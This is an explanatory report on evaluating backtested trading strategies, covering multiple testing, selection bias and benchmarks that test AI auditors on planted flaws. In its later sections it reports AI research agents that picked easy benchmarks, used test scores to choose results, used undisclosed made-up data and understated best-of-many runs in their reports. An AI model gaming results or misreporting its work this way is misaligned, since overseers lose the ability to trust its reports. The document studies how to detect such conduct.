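The online platform Quantopian recorded how many backtests were run on each algorithm, which the banks' data did not include. *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki et al., 2016) examined 888 Quantopian algorithms with at least six months of later data. The backtest's Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. But six months is so short that, if the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even someone who knew every true ratio could explain only about 11% of the variation in results. A more telling finding is that the gap between backtested and later performance grew with the number of backtests run, as the theory of multiple testing predicts.

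Index providers also use backtests to fill in the years before an index existed. Vanguard's *Joined at the Hip* (2012) found that indexes for exchange-traded funds typically beat the US market in the backtested years but not after they went live.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) marketing rule requires an adviser who advertises hypothetical performance to keep it relevant to the audience. The adviser must also give readers enough information to understand the criteria, assumptions, risks and limitations of the figures. The rule does not expressly require the adviser to state how many strategies it tried, so an investor may still have to ask.

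### The evidence behind AI trading claims

Few trading systems built on language models have a live record long enough for this comparison, so auditors have checked the quality of the evidence instead. Zhang audited 91 papers, and fixed the list, the criteria, the analysis script and five predictions before coding began. Language models did the coding and had to support each entry with a quotation, which a script checked against the paper. A second coder, working blind on 18 papers, agreed with the first on 89% to 100% of them, depending on the criterion. Of the 91 papers, 75 contained a trading test.

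| What the paper did | Share of the 75 |
|---|---|
| Deducted no trading costs | 51% |
| Deducted costs at a flat rate | 40% |
| Modelled costs from data | 9% |
| Tested after the training cutoff, tested live, or used a model trained only on earlier text | 28% |
| Reported a result adjusted for multiple testing | 9% |
| Combined deducted costs, a control for model memory and a trial count | 7% |

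The median test lasted 12 months. A Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of about 1, so the median headline ratio of 2.0 would give a t-statistic of only 2, before adjusting for the strategy search.

The 28% in the table is a fairer summary of the field than Zhang's finding that 98% of papers whose test might overlap the model's training data had no control for it. The 98% covers only the 51 papers not known to have tested after the training cutoff. Testing after the cutoff is the most common control, so leaving out the papers known to have used it made a high figure almost certain.

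Two of Zhang's five predictions held. Test windows were short, and most papers with a possible overlap did not address it. More papers reported a trial count than Zhang had predicted. Zhang also expected higher Sharpe ratios in papers with shorter tests or no costs, but the 13 usable ratios were too few to tell. Zhang sells research tools in this area and has published the codes and quotations so that others can check them.

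Xu and colleagues read 18 papers more closely and found a clear case of selection in FinMem, one of the two agents that FINSABER retested. FinMem's developers chose the agent's risk setting by comparing returns in the test period. They ran the agent five times and reported a significance test, but neither step corrects for that choice. None of the 18 papers calculated a deflated Sharpe ratio or a probability of backtest overfitting. Xu and colleagues also cite a rerun of another agent, TradingAgents, in which costs cut the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22, so leaving out costs can matter as much as overfitting.

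Neither audit shows that these systems lose money. An evaluator is wrong to treat a missing cost model as proof that a strategy is worthless, because the omission only weakens the evidence that the strategy works.

### What later returns can label

Suppose 100 strategies go live, 20 with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and 80 that are worthless. Over five years, about 17 of the good ones and 40 of the worthless ones will return more than Treasury bills. If a researcher labels those 57 as sound, about 70% of the labels will be wrong.

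Suppose the researcher uses these labels to score evaluators. A perfect evaluator approves only the 20 good strategies. Its verdicts match the labels for the 17 good strategies that made money and the 40 worthless ones that didn't, 57 in all. An evaluator that approves all 100 strategies also matches 57 labels. The researcher can tell the two evaluators apart by comparing average returns instead. The strategies that the perfect evaluator approved should have an average Sharpe ratio of about 0.5 and those it rejected about zero, a difference of 4.5 standard errors if the strategies are independent. Real strategies often rise and fall together, so a researcher would need more of them.

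Genuine strategies also fail for reasons that no reader could have found in the original evidence. Investors may crowd into a factor after publication, or a period that favored that type of factor may end. An evaluator that accepted such a strategy judged the evidence correctly, even though the buyer lost money.

How well failure can be predicted also depends on how it is defined. Liu trained a statistical model on the backtests of strategies launched earlier and used it to predict which later ones would fail. The score was the chance that the model ranked a random failure as riskier than a random success, so guessing gives 0.5. For strategies meant to earn a return, the model scored 0.81 when failure meant a large drop from the backtested performance, but 0.48 when it meant losing money in the first year. Large drops are easy to predict because strategies with very high backtested performance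 have further to fall. An AI evaluator could do well under that definition by marking down every strategy with a high backtested return, without reading its method.

Later returns cannot establish that a particular strategy was overfit, because overfitting depends on how the author chose the strategy. Quantopian's records come closest to showing this, since they include the number of backtests. The lists of published factors and the banks' data contain only the strategies that someone chose to publish or sell.

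Chen and Zimmermann, and Jensen and colleagues, have released their data and code, but language models may have learned in training which famous factors failed. A model is less likely to have learned the outcomes in Liu's data, which come from a private source with the institutions' names removed. But Liu cannot share the data under the licence, so outsiders could not check the results of a test that used them.

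## What a report can and cannot reveal

An evaluator can catch only errors that leave some trace in the material it receives. Some errors appear in the report itself. For example, if the vendor supplies its code and one line uses tomorrow's closing price to decide today's trades, anyone who understands that line can find the error without guessing how the vendor behaved.

Other errors don't appear in the report but can be inferred from details that would be surprising if the vendor had made no error. If a backtest begins on 24 March 2020, the day after US shares reached the bottom of that year's crash, the vendor may have chosen the start date for its effect on the results. A rule that buys a share when its price is 1.37% above its 47-day average suggests that someone tried the neighbouring settings. Suppose 10% of vendors who test a single rule would choose such unusual numbers, compared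 with 70% of those who try many. The numbers are then useful evidence of a search, with a likelihood ratio of 7, but an evaluator that treated them as proof would wrongly accuse 10% of the vendors who tested only one rule.

Simple arithmetic can sometimes show that a reported number is wrong. A success rate of 71% on 12 trades is impossible, because 8 winners give 67% and 9 give 75%. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes two tools for such checks. GRIM looks for averages that are impossible given the sample size, and statcheck recalculates p-values from the published test statistics. Statcheck's developers ran it on roughly 250,000 p-values from psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers.

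These checks cannot detect an error that leaves no trace in the material being checked. Suppose the vendor ran 1,000 strategies, deleted the records of 999 and described the winner accurately. The code and arithmetic would be correct, and nothing in the brochure would refer to the other strategies.

An error that can't be seen in a report can be visible in the code or transcripts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a paper whose text did not disclose that test data had leaked into training. An AI reviewer suspected a leak, but only the code could confirm it. An expert who read the code then found another bug that the AI reviewer had missed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a similar case, InnovationEval, in which AI agents made many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents' reports mentioned this in passing or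 not at all, but their transcripts showed that they knew about it.

### Two identical reports

Suppose vendor A tested one strategy, while vendor B tested 1,000, kept the best and deleted the rest. By coincidence the two strategies are the same, so the code and the daily returns match, and the brochures agree word for word. The claim that no evaluator can tell A from B rests on three premises:

1. The evaluator sees only the brochure, and otherwise knows only general facts that apply equally to both vendors.
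2. The two brochures are identical.
3. The verdict depends only on what the evaluator sees and knows, and on chance, such as the random draws in a language model's output.

The evaluator therefore flags both brochures with the same probability. If that probability is 80%, it correctly flags B 80% of the time but also wrongly flags A 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 1, however strict the evaluator is. On a test of such pairs, every evaluator has an expected accuracy of 50%. A more capable model would do no better, because none of the premises depends on the model's ability.

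Anyone who denies the third premise must suppose that the deleted trials affect the verdict even though the evaluator receives no information about them. The coincidence in the second premise is possible because each of B's 1,000 trials is an ordinary backtest that someone could have run alone. A 50-day rule produces the same returns whether the vendor tried it first or 700th. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) makes the same point about studies in which a language model labels the data. In such studies, a reader of the final paper cannot distinguish a genuine discovery from a result the researchers found by adjusting the model's configuration.

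Of the premises, the first fails most often in practice, because an evaluator can usually find out more. Even where it holds, the conclusion applies only to pairs of identical reports. It doesn't imply that an evaluator should think honest testing and a wide search equally likely.

### Background rates and incentives

Suppose half of all vendors test one strategy and half test 1,000, and each vendor has a 1% chance of including a genuine strategy, with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.5, among those tested. A vendor who tests one strategy will see a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 or better about 0.5% of the time, and a vendor who tests 1,000 will see at least one such result about a third of the time. If vendors advertise their best result, about 98% of the brochures that show 1.5 or better come from vendors who tested 1,000 strategies, and only about 3% describe a genuine strategy. An evaluator that knows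 these rates can be fairly sure that such a brochure came from a search, even if nothing in it looks wrong.

This is consistent with the argument from identical reports, because the evaluator will also give vendor A a 98% chance of having searched. Its probabilities are right across all vendors but unfair to A. They also depend heavily on the assumed share of vendors that search. If only one vendor in 100 searches, the share of such brochures that come from a search falls to about 38%, and the chance that the strategy is genuine rises to about 57%. Nobody has good figures for how many vendors search. Zhang's audit of trading papers measures only how often papers leave out the search.

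An offer can help distinguish vendors if it costs some of them more than others. Suppose a vendor promises to refund its fee if the strategy fails to beat Treasury bills over the next two years. The vendor would have to pay about 2% of the time if the strategy's true Sharpe ratio were 1.5, and half the time if the strategy were worthless. The promise is therefore good evidence that the vendor believes in the strategy, but much weaker evidence that the vendor is right, because a vendor fooled by its own search will make the same promise.

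### Asking for the records

If the evaluator asks for the log of trials, A can show one entry and B should have to show 1,000, which distinguishes the two vendors. But if B deletes 999 entries from the log, the evaluator again cannot tell them apart, even with both the brochure and the log. A log is therefore useful only to the extent that it is hard to alter afterwards. *ProbeAudit* (2026), which studies how AI scientists choose experiments, notes that if a log shows only the winning experiment, a reader cannot tell whether the choice rested on evidence or luck. It recommends that an agent declare its list of candidates and its budget before it sees any results.

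The evaluator also has to check which run a number in the log came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims in papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files, but they came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A check that only looked for the number somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of them. Likewise, finding the vendor's 1.5 in its log shows that some backtest produced it, but the evaluator still has to identify which one and count the others.

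If an AI agent did the search, the evaluator can ask for the agent too. Gunsilius and colleagues reset an agent after it has first chosen an analysis and rerun it on many random subsets of the data. They split the subsets into two groups by whether that first analysis gives a p-value at least as low as the original one. An agent whose choice did not depend on the results should choose the first analysis equally often in both groups.

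In one example, an agent studied whether immigration reduces public support for welfare and reported a p-value of 0.0123. It chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable reruns (15.8%) but in only 32 of 500 unfavourable ones (6.4%). The correction follows from Bayes' rule. If there is no real effect, a p-value this low occurs with probability p, and the agent then reports the analysis with probability a. A higher p-value occurs with probability 1 − p, and the agent then reports the analysis with probability b. Among the times when the agent reports this analysis, the share with a p-value this low is:

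corrected p = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

With p = 0.0123, a = 0.158 and b = 0.064, the corrected p-value is about 0.030. The result is weaker than the agent reported but still significant at the 5% level.

This method can reveal a search that left no trace in the report, but it covers only the agent's own choices. It assumes that the prompt did not depend on the data. If a person ran the agent with 1,000 different prompts and kept the best result, rerunning the final prompt would not reveal the other 999.

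### What thousands of results reveal

Thousands of reports together might reveal selection that no single report shows. Researchers who look for p-hacking often draw a histogram of published t-statistics and check for oddities, such as an excess of results just above 1.96. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (Faridani, 2026) shows when such a histogram can reveal selection.

If everyone reports honestly, each t-statistic is a true effect, measured in standard errors, plus noise from a standard normal distribution. The histogram of these t-statistics is then the distribution of true effects blurred by that noise. Selective reporting is undetectable if the histogram it produces could also have come from honest reporting of a different set of true effects.

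Reporting the best of several results can be undetectable in this sense. Suppose true effects follow a standard normal distribution, and each researcher runs two tests of the same effect and reports the higher t-statistic. The reported figure is one normal draw (the effect) plus the larger of two others (the noise). An honest literature would produce exactly the same histogram if each true effect were the larger of two normal draws and the noise were a single draw. Its true effects would be larger on average.

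Faridani extends this to the best of k independent tests of the same effect. The selection cannot be detected if the true effects include a normally distributed component with a variance of at least 1 − 1/k. This threshold is always below 1, so a component with a variance of 1 can hide a search of any size. With five years of data, a t-statistic of 1 corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.45. If vendors' true Sharpe ratios include a normally distributed component with a standard deviation of 0.45, and the strategies each vendor tries are equally good, a histogram of their best results cannot prove that anyone searched.

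Faridani describes two other practices that can leave no trace whatever the true effects are:

- **Choosing the smaller standard error.** A researcher reports the estimate honestly but picks the smaller of two standard errors, only one of which is valid. If the invalid one is half the right size, two-sided tests will find a significant effect in about 33% of cases where none exists, instead of 5%. The histogram looks like that of an honest literature with many real effects.
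- **Publishing what is probably important.** An editor publishes each result with a probability equal to the chance, given that result, that the true effect is positive. If true effects follow a standard normal distribution, the histogram looks as if every published effect were positive, but a third of them are negative.

Other practices are always detectable in the distribution of reported results. If researchers run a second test only when the first is not significant, the histogram jumps at the significance threshold. Honest reporting produces a histogram too smooth to have such a jump. Reporting only the best of several results is also detectable if every true effect is zero. With eight independent tests per researcher, the reported t-statistics have a variance of 0.37, while honest reporting would give a variance of at least 1.

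Earlier tests check for particular oddities such as jumps. Faridani's projection test instead measures the distance between the observed histogram and the closest one that honest reporting could produce, and flags a distance too large to be chance. With enough data, it will find every detectable form of selection. It also allows for rounding, which can create false bumps in a histogram.

Faridani applied the projection test to 19,155 t-statistics from 641 articles in leading economics journals. It found significant distortion in all four types of study examined, regardless of how Faridani treated rounding. Seven older tests found none after Faridani added random noise to undo the rounding. The projection test also found no significant distortion in 17,680 outcomes from large medical trials. This doesn't show that the medical researchers reported everything, since selection that the test can't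 detect would give the same result. When true effects vary widely, no valid test can reliably detect selection by a small minority of researchers, roughly 1% in a collection of 10,000 results.

The projection test could at most show the investor that vendors as a group select their results. It cannot show whether this vendor did so, because a brochure with a t-statistic of 3.35 adds only one point to the histogram.

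### How AI scientists chose what to report

AI scientist systems use language models to carry out research projects from the idea to the finished paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, using a task they invented so that the models could not have seen it in training. Each item was a row of coloured shapes that was accepted or rejected according to a hidden rule. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The systems had to develop a program that learned to predict which rows were accepted.

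Luo and colleagues looked for four flaws in two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. To test whether the systems picked easy benchmarks, they offered 20 datasets of increasing difficulty under meaningless names. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list, whatever the order. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous scores, 47% of its choices came from the easiest group, compared with 18% when it could not. Neither system trained on the test data, but both sometimes used a small sample or made-up data, and did not always say so in the papers they wrote. Luo and colleagues found no deliberate misuse of metrics, although the order in which the prompt listed the metrics affected which ones the systems reported.

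The fourth flaw, post-hoc selection, is closest to the vendor's case. It means choosing what to report after seeing the test results, as a vendor might choose a strategy by its results in the holdout year. Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects. Each project's candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. The researchers asked each system to choose the best candidate, then reversed only the test scores and asked again. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices both times.

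| System and candidate | Chosen with original test scores | Chosen with reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, best in training | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory, worst in training | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, best in training | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2, worst in training | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems clearly used the test scores to choose a candidate, so the test data are no longer a holdout. This is true even if they were avoiding a candidate with good training scores and poor test scores, which might be defensible because that pattern is a sign of overfitting.

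### An auditor with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model could detect the four flaws in finished projects. For each flaw they assembled 200 projects, half with the flaw and half without, and planted the flaw where it was rare. The model received either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code. In both cases the prompt named the flaw and listed signs to look for.

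| Flaw | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

When the auditor saw only the paper, its recall for post-hoc selection was 32% and its false-positive rate was 25%, so it was about 1.3 times as likely to flag a paper with post-hoc selection as one without it. With the logs and code, recall rose to 67% while the false-positive rate hardly changed, at 27%, which raised that ratio to about 2.5. The auditor still missed a third of the cases, although the logs and code contained the evidence.

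Luo and colleagues report a p-value below one in ten million for all four flaws, but readers can calculate that the value for post-hoc selection is about 0.001, since correct answers rose from 107 to 140 out of 200. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than stated. The printed prompt for this flaw also ends with a question about whether the paper involves "data leakage", which is a different flaw. If the auditor received that wording, it may have lowered the auditor's score.

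The auditor was a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash from May 2025, a fast, inexpensive model that is now about a year and a half old. A better reader might exceed its 51% by inferring selection from clues that this model overlooked. The argument from identical reports does not rule this out, because the 200 papers differed from one another.

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, come closest. They took 50 claims from the output of each of three research agents and altered 25 in each set to make the results look better. They then asked an auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to find the altered claims and scored it by F1, which combines the share of altered claims it found with the share of its flags that were correct. The auditor scored 0.965 with the detailed logs of their own system, DiscoveryAgent, but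 0.268 with the report alone, which is worse than the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging every claim.

A strong model can therefore find false statements when it has good records. But an accurate report of the best of 1,000 trials doesn't contradict the log the way an altered number does. Queen and colleagues came closest to testing selection with a report from which someone had deleted a warning that an agent had used the same data both to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the deletion, although the evidence was in the logs, scattered across separate experiments.

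Records also help human reviewers, especially when they have help reading them. Queen and colleagues gave eight people an hour to find errors planted in a paper. The four who had only the paper and code found an average of 0.25 errors each, while the four who also had the logs and an AI auditor found 3.5. In *FARS* (2026), reviewers of automatically generated papers checked the claims against the code, logs and raw outputs. They described at least one research integrity problem in 124 of 282 reviews, but without a comparison group it is unclear how many they would have found from the papers alone.

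### A verdict on the vendor

A competent evaluator should begin by noting that the vendor's brochure omits the number of strategies tried, and that a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 is strong evidence if only one strategy was tried but weak evidence if it is the best of 1,000. It should not call the strategy either sound or overfit based on the brochure alone.

It should then ask for what would settle the question:

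- the number of strategies and settings tried, including abandoned ones
- a dated log that the vendor could not have edited later
- the daily returns of every trial
- the date on which the vendor fixed the rule, and the returns since then

Meanwhile, the evaluator can give a conditional verdict. Assuming, as before, a 1% chance that the vendor's trials included a genuine strategy, the strategy is more likely than not to be genuine only if the vendor tried about 12 or fewer independent versions. An investor can act on that as soon as the vendor answers. If the vendor has no records, the evaluator has to rely on how often vendors search, and should state the rate it assumed. It shouldn't treat missing records as proof of a search, because vendor A may not have kept any either.

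Researchers who test evaluators need to accept "cannot tell" as an answer. If the only permitted answers are "sound" and "overfit", a model that guesses will be right about half the time on identical pairs, while a model that correctly answers "cannot tell" will score zero.

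## Spotting planted flaws without accusing sound strategies

Even when a report contains a trace of an error, an evaluator has to find it and must also pass reports without errors. The most direct test of both abilities is a set of 48 matched pairs that Ulesov and colleagues built in September 2026.

The pairs cover eight types of flaw, with six examples of each, and every item exists both as a prose description and as code. The open prompt asks for an audit without naming possible flaws. A second prompt adds a list of the eight types, and a third adds both the list and a warning that sound backtests are common. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the main model, received all three prompts in both formats, while GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite received them with code only.

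A program with fixed rules scored the answers. It checked whether the model named the planted flaw, cited the lines that contained it, and proposed a suitable fix. It also counted how many clean controls the model flagged.

### One pair

In one pair, the clean backtest leaves a 21-day gap between the data used to fit the strategy and the data used to test it. The returns the strategy learns to predict cover separate periods, so none spans both sets. Each signal takes effect one step later, orders are filled at the next opening price, and costs are deducted.

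The flawed version calculates the next period's return and buys whenever that return is positive, which requires knowing the future. DeepSeek V4 Flash correctly reported look-ahead when given the open prompt, citing the right lines and giving its confidence as 1.00.

It also flagged the clean version for data leakage, with a confidence of 0.85. It cited the lines that set the separate periods and the 21-day gap, which are there to prevent leakage. A reader who saw only this answer might have thought the finding was competent. Many of the other false flags were similar. One was for unrealistic trading costs, but the line cited as evidence charges 0.1% per trade plus half the gap between buying and selling prices.

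### The same flaws under three prompts

DeepSeek V4 Flash's results depended heavily on the prompt:

| Prompt and format | Flawed backtests caught, of 48 | Sound backtests flagged, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Open, prose | 39 | 18 |
| Open, code | 35 | 45 |
| List of flaws, prose | 48 | 1 |
| List of flaws, code | 48 | 10 |
| List and warning, prose | 48 | 0 |
| List and warning, code | 48 | 0 |

The list raised recall to 100% and removed most of the false flags. The warning then removed the remaining ten false flags on code. This is unlikely to be luck, because ten changed verdicts would all go the same way by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

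The warning did not appear to make the model miss any flaws, but the test was unlikely to show such an effect. The model already caught every flaw with the list alone, so these flaws may have been too easy to reveal whether the warning makes a model miss harder ones. The warning was also true, since half the backtests were sound. Ulesov and colleagues did not test a misleading warning, though an investor who collects brochures from vendors that search widely may face a batch in which few backtests are sound. They also did not test the warning without the list.

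Given the same list and warning, the other models behaved differently. GPT-4o mini caught all 48 flaws in the code but still flagged 38 of the 48 sound controls. GPT-4.1 mini caught all 48 and flagged 8 controls. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite flagged no controls but missed 6 flaws. Ranked by recall alone, GPT-4o mini would tie with DeepSeek V4 Flash and place ahead of Gemini, although it is by far the least reliable of the four.

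When given the list and the warning, DeepSeek V4 Flash cited the right lines in all 48 flawed programs, but in six of them it proposed a fix that didn't suit the flaw.

### What a flag is worth

Half the backtests in this test were flawed, but an investor may face a different mix. Suppose 20 of 100 backtests are flawed and the model performs as it did in the test. With the open prompt on code, it would catch about 15 of the 20 flawed backtests but also flag 75 of the 80 sound ones, so about 16% of its flags would be right. With the list, it would catch all 20 and flag about 17 sound ones, so about 55% of its flags would be right.

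The same calculation for other shares of flawed backtests gives the chance that a flag is right:

| Model, prompt and format | 5% flawed | 20% flawed | 50% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, open, code | 4% | 16% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, open, prose | 10% | 35% | 68% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, list, code | 20% | 55% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, list and warning, code | 24% | 60% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini, list and warning, code | 6% | 24% | 56% |

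DeepSeek V4 Flash made no false flags when given the list and the warning, but 48 controls are too few to establish that its flags are always correct. The 95% interval for its false-positive rate on code extends up to 7.4%. At that rate, 77% of its flags would be correct if 20% of backtests were flawed.

The 16% for the open prompt may be slightly too low. The scoring program searches for the name of the planted flaw, so the model may have flagged some of the 13 "missed" backtests for something else. That seems likely, since it flagged nearly everything. But even if it flagged all 48 flawed backtests, a flag would be right only 21% of the time, and the investor would have known before the audit that 20% of the backtests were flawed.

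### Flaws the model didn't look for

The open prompt's misses were concentrated in a few types of flaw:

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Caught in prose, of 6 | Caught in code, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead | A decision uses later information | 6 | 6 |
| Survivorship | The data leave out failures | 6 | 6 |
| Data snooping | The same data suggest and confirm the strategy | 6 | 6 |
| Overlapping labels | A return to be predicted spans the fitting and test data | 6 | 5 |
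| Unrealistic fills or costs | Trades are cheaper than they could have been | 5 | 5 |
| P-hacked stop or rule | The best of several variants becomes the rule | 6 | 4 |
| Regime overfit | The rule suits one kind of market | 4 | 2 |
| Full-sample preprocessing | Data preparation draws on the whole history | 0 | 1 |

Rescaling each day's data by an average that includes later years is an example of full-sample preprocessing. The model missed full-sample preprocessing in 11 of 12 cases with the open prompt and caught it every time with the list, so it could recognise the flaw but usually didn't check for it without the list. It did equally well on flaws that Ulesov and colleagues judged obvious and those they judged subtle. In code, it caught 12 of 16 of each kind.

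Six examples per type support only rough comparisons. One catch in six is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%, and six in six is compatible with any rate above about 61%.

The perfect score for data snooping doesn't mean that the model would detect an undisclosed search. Every planted flaw is in specific lines that the model can cite. The hypothetical vendor's brochure has no such lines, because deleted trials may leave no trace in a report.

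### Sceptical roles and stated confidence

Telling a model to be sceptical can make it flag more sound programs. Ulesov and colleagues changed only the role in DeepSeek V4 Flash's prompt, keeping the list and the warning. The model flagged none of the 48 sound programs as an auditor, one as a quantitative reviewer, five as a sceptical reviewer and six as a risk manager. It caught every flaw as an auditor, so the other roles could not improve on its recall, and it missed two as a risk manager.

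The effect is plausible but rests on only five changed verdicts. If the sceptical role made no difference, all five would still go the same way about 6% of the time. The experiment couldn't test whether scepticism helps when the evaluator is missing flaws, which would be more useful to know.

High stated confidence did not reliably indicate a correct flag. When the model stated a confidence above 0.85, it still flagged 35% of the sound controls as flawed.

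Filtering by confidence would probably remove more answers from the weaker roles, although Ulesov and colleagues argue that it would discard the better roles' flags first. In their results, average confidence was about 0.95 for the auditor and the quantitative reviewer, 0.93 for the sceptical reviewer and 0.91 for the risk manager. The last two roles produced 11 of the 12 false flags. The differences in confidence are small, though, and the averages cover all answers rather than just the flags.

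### How far these results carry

All four models are small and inexpensive, and GPT-4o mini dates from 2024. A leading model of late 2026 might flag far fewer sound backtests with the open prompt. The results are better evidence that a model can be good at catching planted flaws and still flag many sound backtests than of how often the best current models make that mistake.

The strategies are also artificial, built from a fixed set of templates. Real backtests are longer and can contain several weaknesses at once. Ulesov and colleagues prepared 16 items for human reviewers but didn't complete that part of the study, so it is unknown how many of the sound controls a professional would have flagged. Each model answered each item once and couldn't run the code or ask questions.

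### Research plans that nobody tampered with

*SoundnessBench* tests judgement on real research, with no planted flaws. It contains 1,099 research plans extracted from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with the results removed. A model reads the hypothesis and planned experiments and decides whether the method is sound. The labels come from the reviewers' soundness scores, and the benchmark leaves out papers with middling scores or large disagreements between reviewers.

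Twelve models took the test with a standard prompt, then with an aggressive one that told them to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong. With a rejection counted as a flag, the averages were:

| Prompt | Unsound plans rejected (recall) | Sound plans rejected (false-positive rate) | Chance that a rejection is right if 20% are unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26% | 8% | 44% |
| Aggressive | 80% | 64% | 24% |

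With the standard prompt, models approved most of the weak plans, the opposite error from the one seen with the open backtest prompt. The difference may come partly from the question, since asking a model to audit code suggests that something is wrong with it, while asking for a judgment of a whole plan lets the model weigh the plan's strengths. The models and the material also differ, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

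Changing the models' threshold for objecting also affected the two tasks differently. The warning about sound backtests removed false flags without causing models to miss any more flawed ones, but the aggressive prompt for research plans caught more unsound plans only by rejecting most of the sound ones too. This would be expected if planted flaws are clear once a model looks for them, while real weaknesses are matters of degree. Under the aggressive prompt, GPT-5.4 went from rejecting 65% of unsound plans and 25% of sound ones to rejecting every plan, so its verdicts no longer distinguished between them. Claude Opus 4.6 handled that prompt better, rejecting 72% of unsound plans and 34% of sound ones.

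A further experiment supports this explanation. When the datasets and measures of success in 100 sound plans were replaced with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. A model that notices an obvious mismatch may therefore still miss an ordinary weakness, and a benchmark of obvious planted flaws would overstate its ability.

The labels are imperfect because the reviewers had seen the full papers, including the results. Twelve researchers therefore judged 327 of the plans without results. The published percentages imply that they agreed with the original labels on about 260 plans (80%), compared with about 56% expected by chance. Models given the standard prompt still approved 65% of the plans that the researchers judged unsound.

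Mislabelled plans also don't explain why the models rejected so many sound plans under the aggressive prompt. With that prompt, they rejected 61% of the sound plans from papers the conference had chosen for special presentation, nearly the same share as for sound plans in general.

### Choosing between a sound design and its flawed copy

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on 1,858 pairs, each containing an experiment from a published machine-learning paper and a copy with one planted flaw. The median edit changes only 2% of the text. The model must pick the sounder design twice, with the order reversed the second time, and scores only if it is right both times. Random guessing would score 25%.

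Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. That probably understates its ability, because Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that several models found easy. They also estimate, from a human check, that only 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. If all of Opus 5's successes came from those valid pairs, it would have been right on about 91% of them. (Three of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Opus 5, or belong to its fellows programme.)

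An investor rarely has a sound copy of the vendor's backtest for comparison, so Ebadian and colleagues also asked models to score each design alone, from 0 to 100. Opus 5 was again the best, but it scored the sound design higher in only 69% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse than when it saw both designs together. A leading model can therefore often tell which of two designs is better, but it cannot reliably judge whether either is good enough.

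Hints also helped on a harder subset, where Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher when told that one design contained a flaw, and higher still when told the type of flaw.

### When the clean items have faults of their own

A low false-positive rate is only meaningful if the clean items are sound. The peer-review benchmark *Auditing AI peer reviewers* planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and used the unaltered papers as controls. Under the structured prompt, GPT-5.5 raised 69 flags on unaltered machine-learning papers. Only 9 were clearly false, so most of the others may point to genuine faults. Real papers are good controls for a particular planted error but poor tests of whether a model can recognize sound work.

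Detection rates in the benchmark also varied widely with the model and the instructions. With a one-sentence request for a referee's report, GPT-5.5 caught 64% of the errors planted in machine-learning papers, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11%. Using 978 lines of instructions raised these rates to 81%, 72% and 51%, but also raised the share of false flags for all three models in that field.

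Artificial controls can have hidden faults as well. For *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) read every flag a model raised on supposedly clean reports and data, and found that some pointed to real defects in how Dong had built those materials. This probably doesn't explain most of the false flags on the backtests, since Ulesov and colleagues say most of those flags named the wrong flaw and cited a legitimate safeguard.

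Dong also tested the auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, on scientific programs that each carried out one step of a larger problem. The auditor read each program eight times, and one serious objection was enough to flag it. When the prompt opened with the whole problem, the auditor flagged 88% of the defective programs and 69% of the correct ones, sometimes because a program did not solve the rest of the problem. When the prompt presented the single step as the task, the rates fell to 73% and 36%. The programs were the same, so the prompt's description of the task caused many of the false flags.

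Repeated readings also flag more correct programs. With the improved prompt, a single reading flagged 62% of the defective programs and 20% of the correct ones, a likelihood ratio of about 3.1. Eight readings caught more defects, but the ratio fell to about 2.0. An investor who asks a model the same question eight times and acts on any objection will turn away more of the honest vendors than one who asks once.

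### Missing evidence and an instruction to hide it

Two smaller tests suggest that models have more trouble with omissions than with visible mistakes. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten papers and found that every system struggled to detect omissions, but it did not measure false positives. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) measured them in a test with 11 flaws planted in short artificial studies. Its main system caught eight flaws with no false alarms, and the three it missed were all omissions on which it gave no verdict. With so few cases, this is only a hint, but omissions matter most with the vendor.

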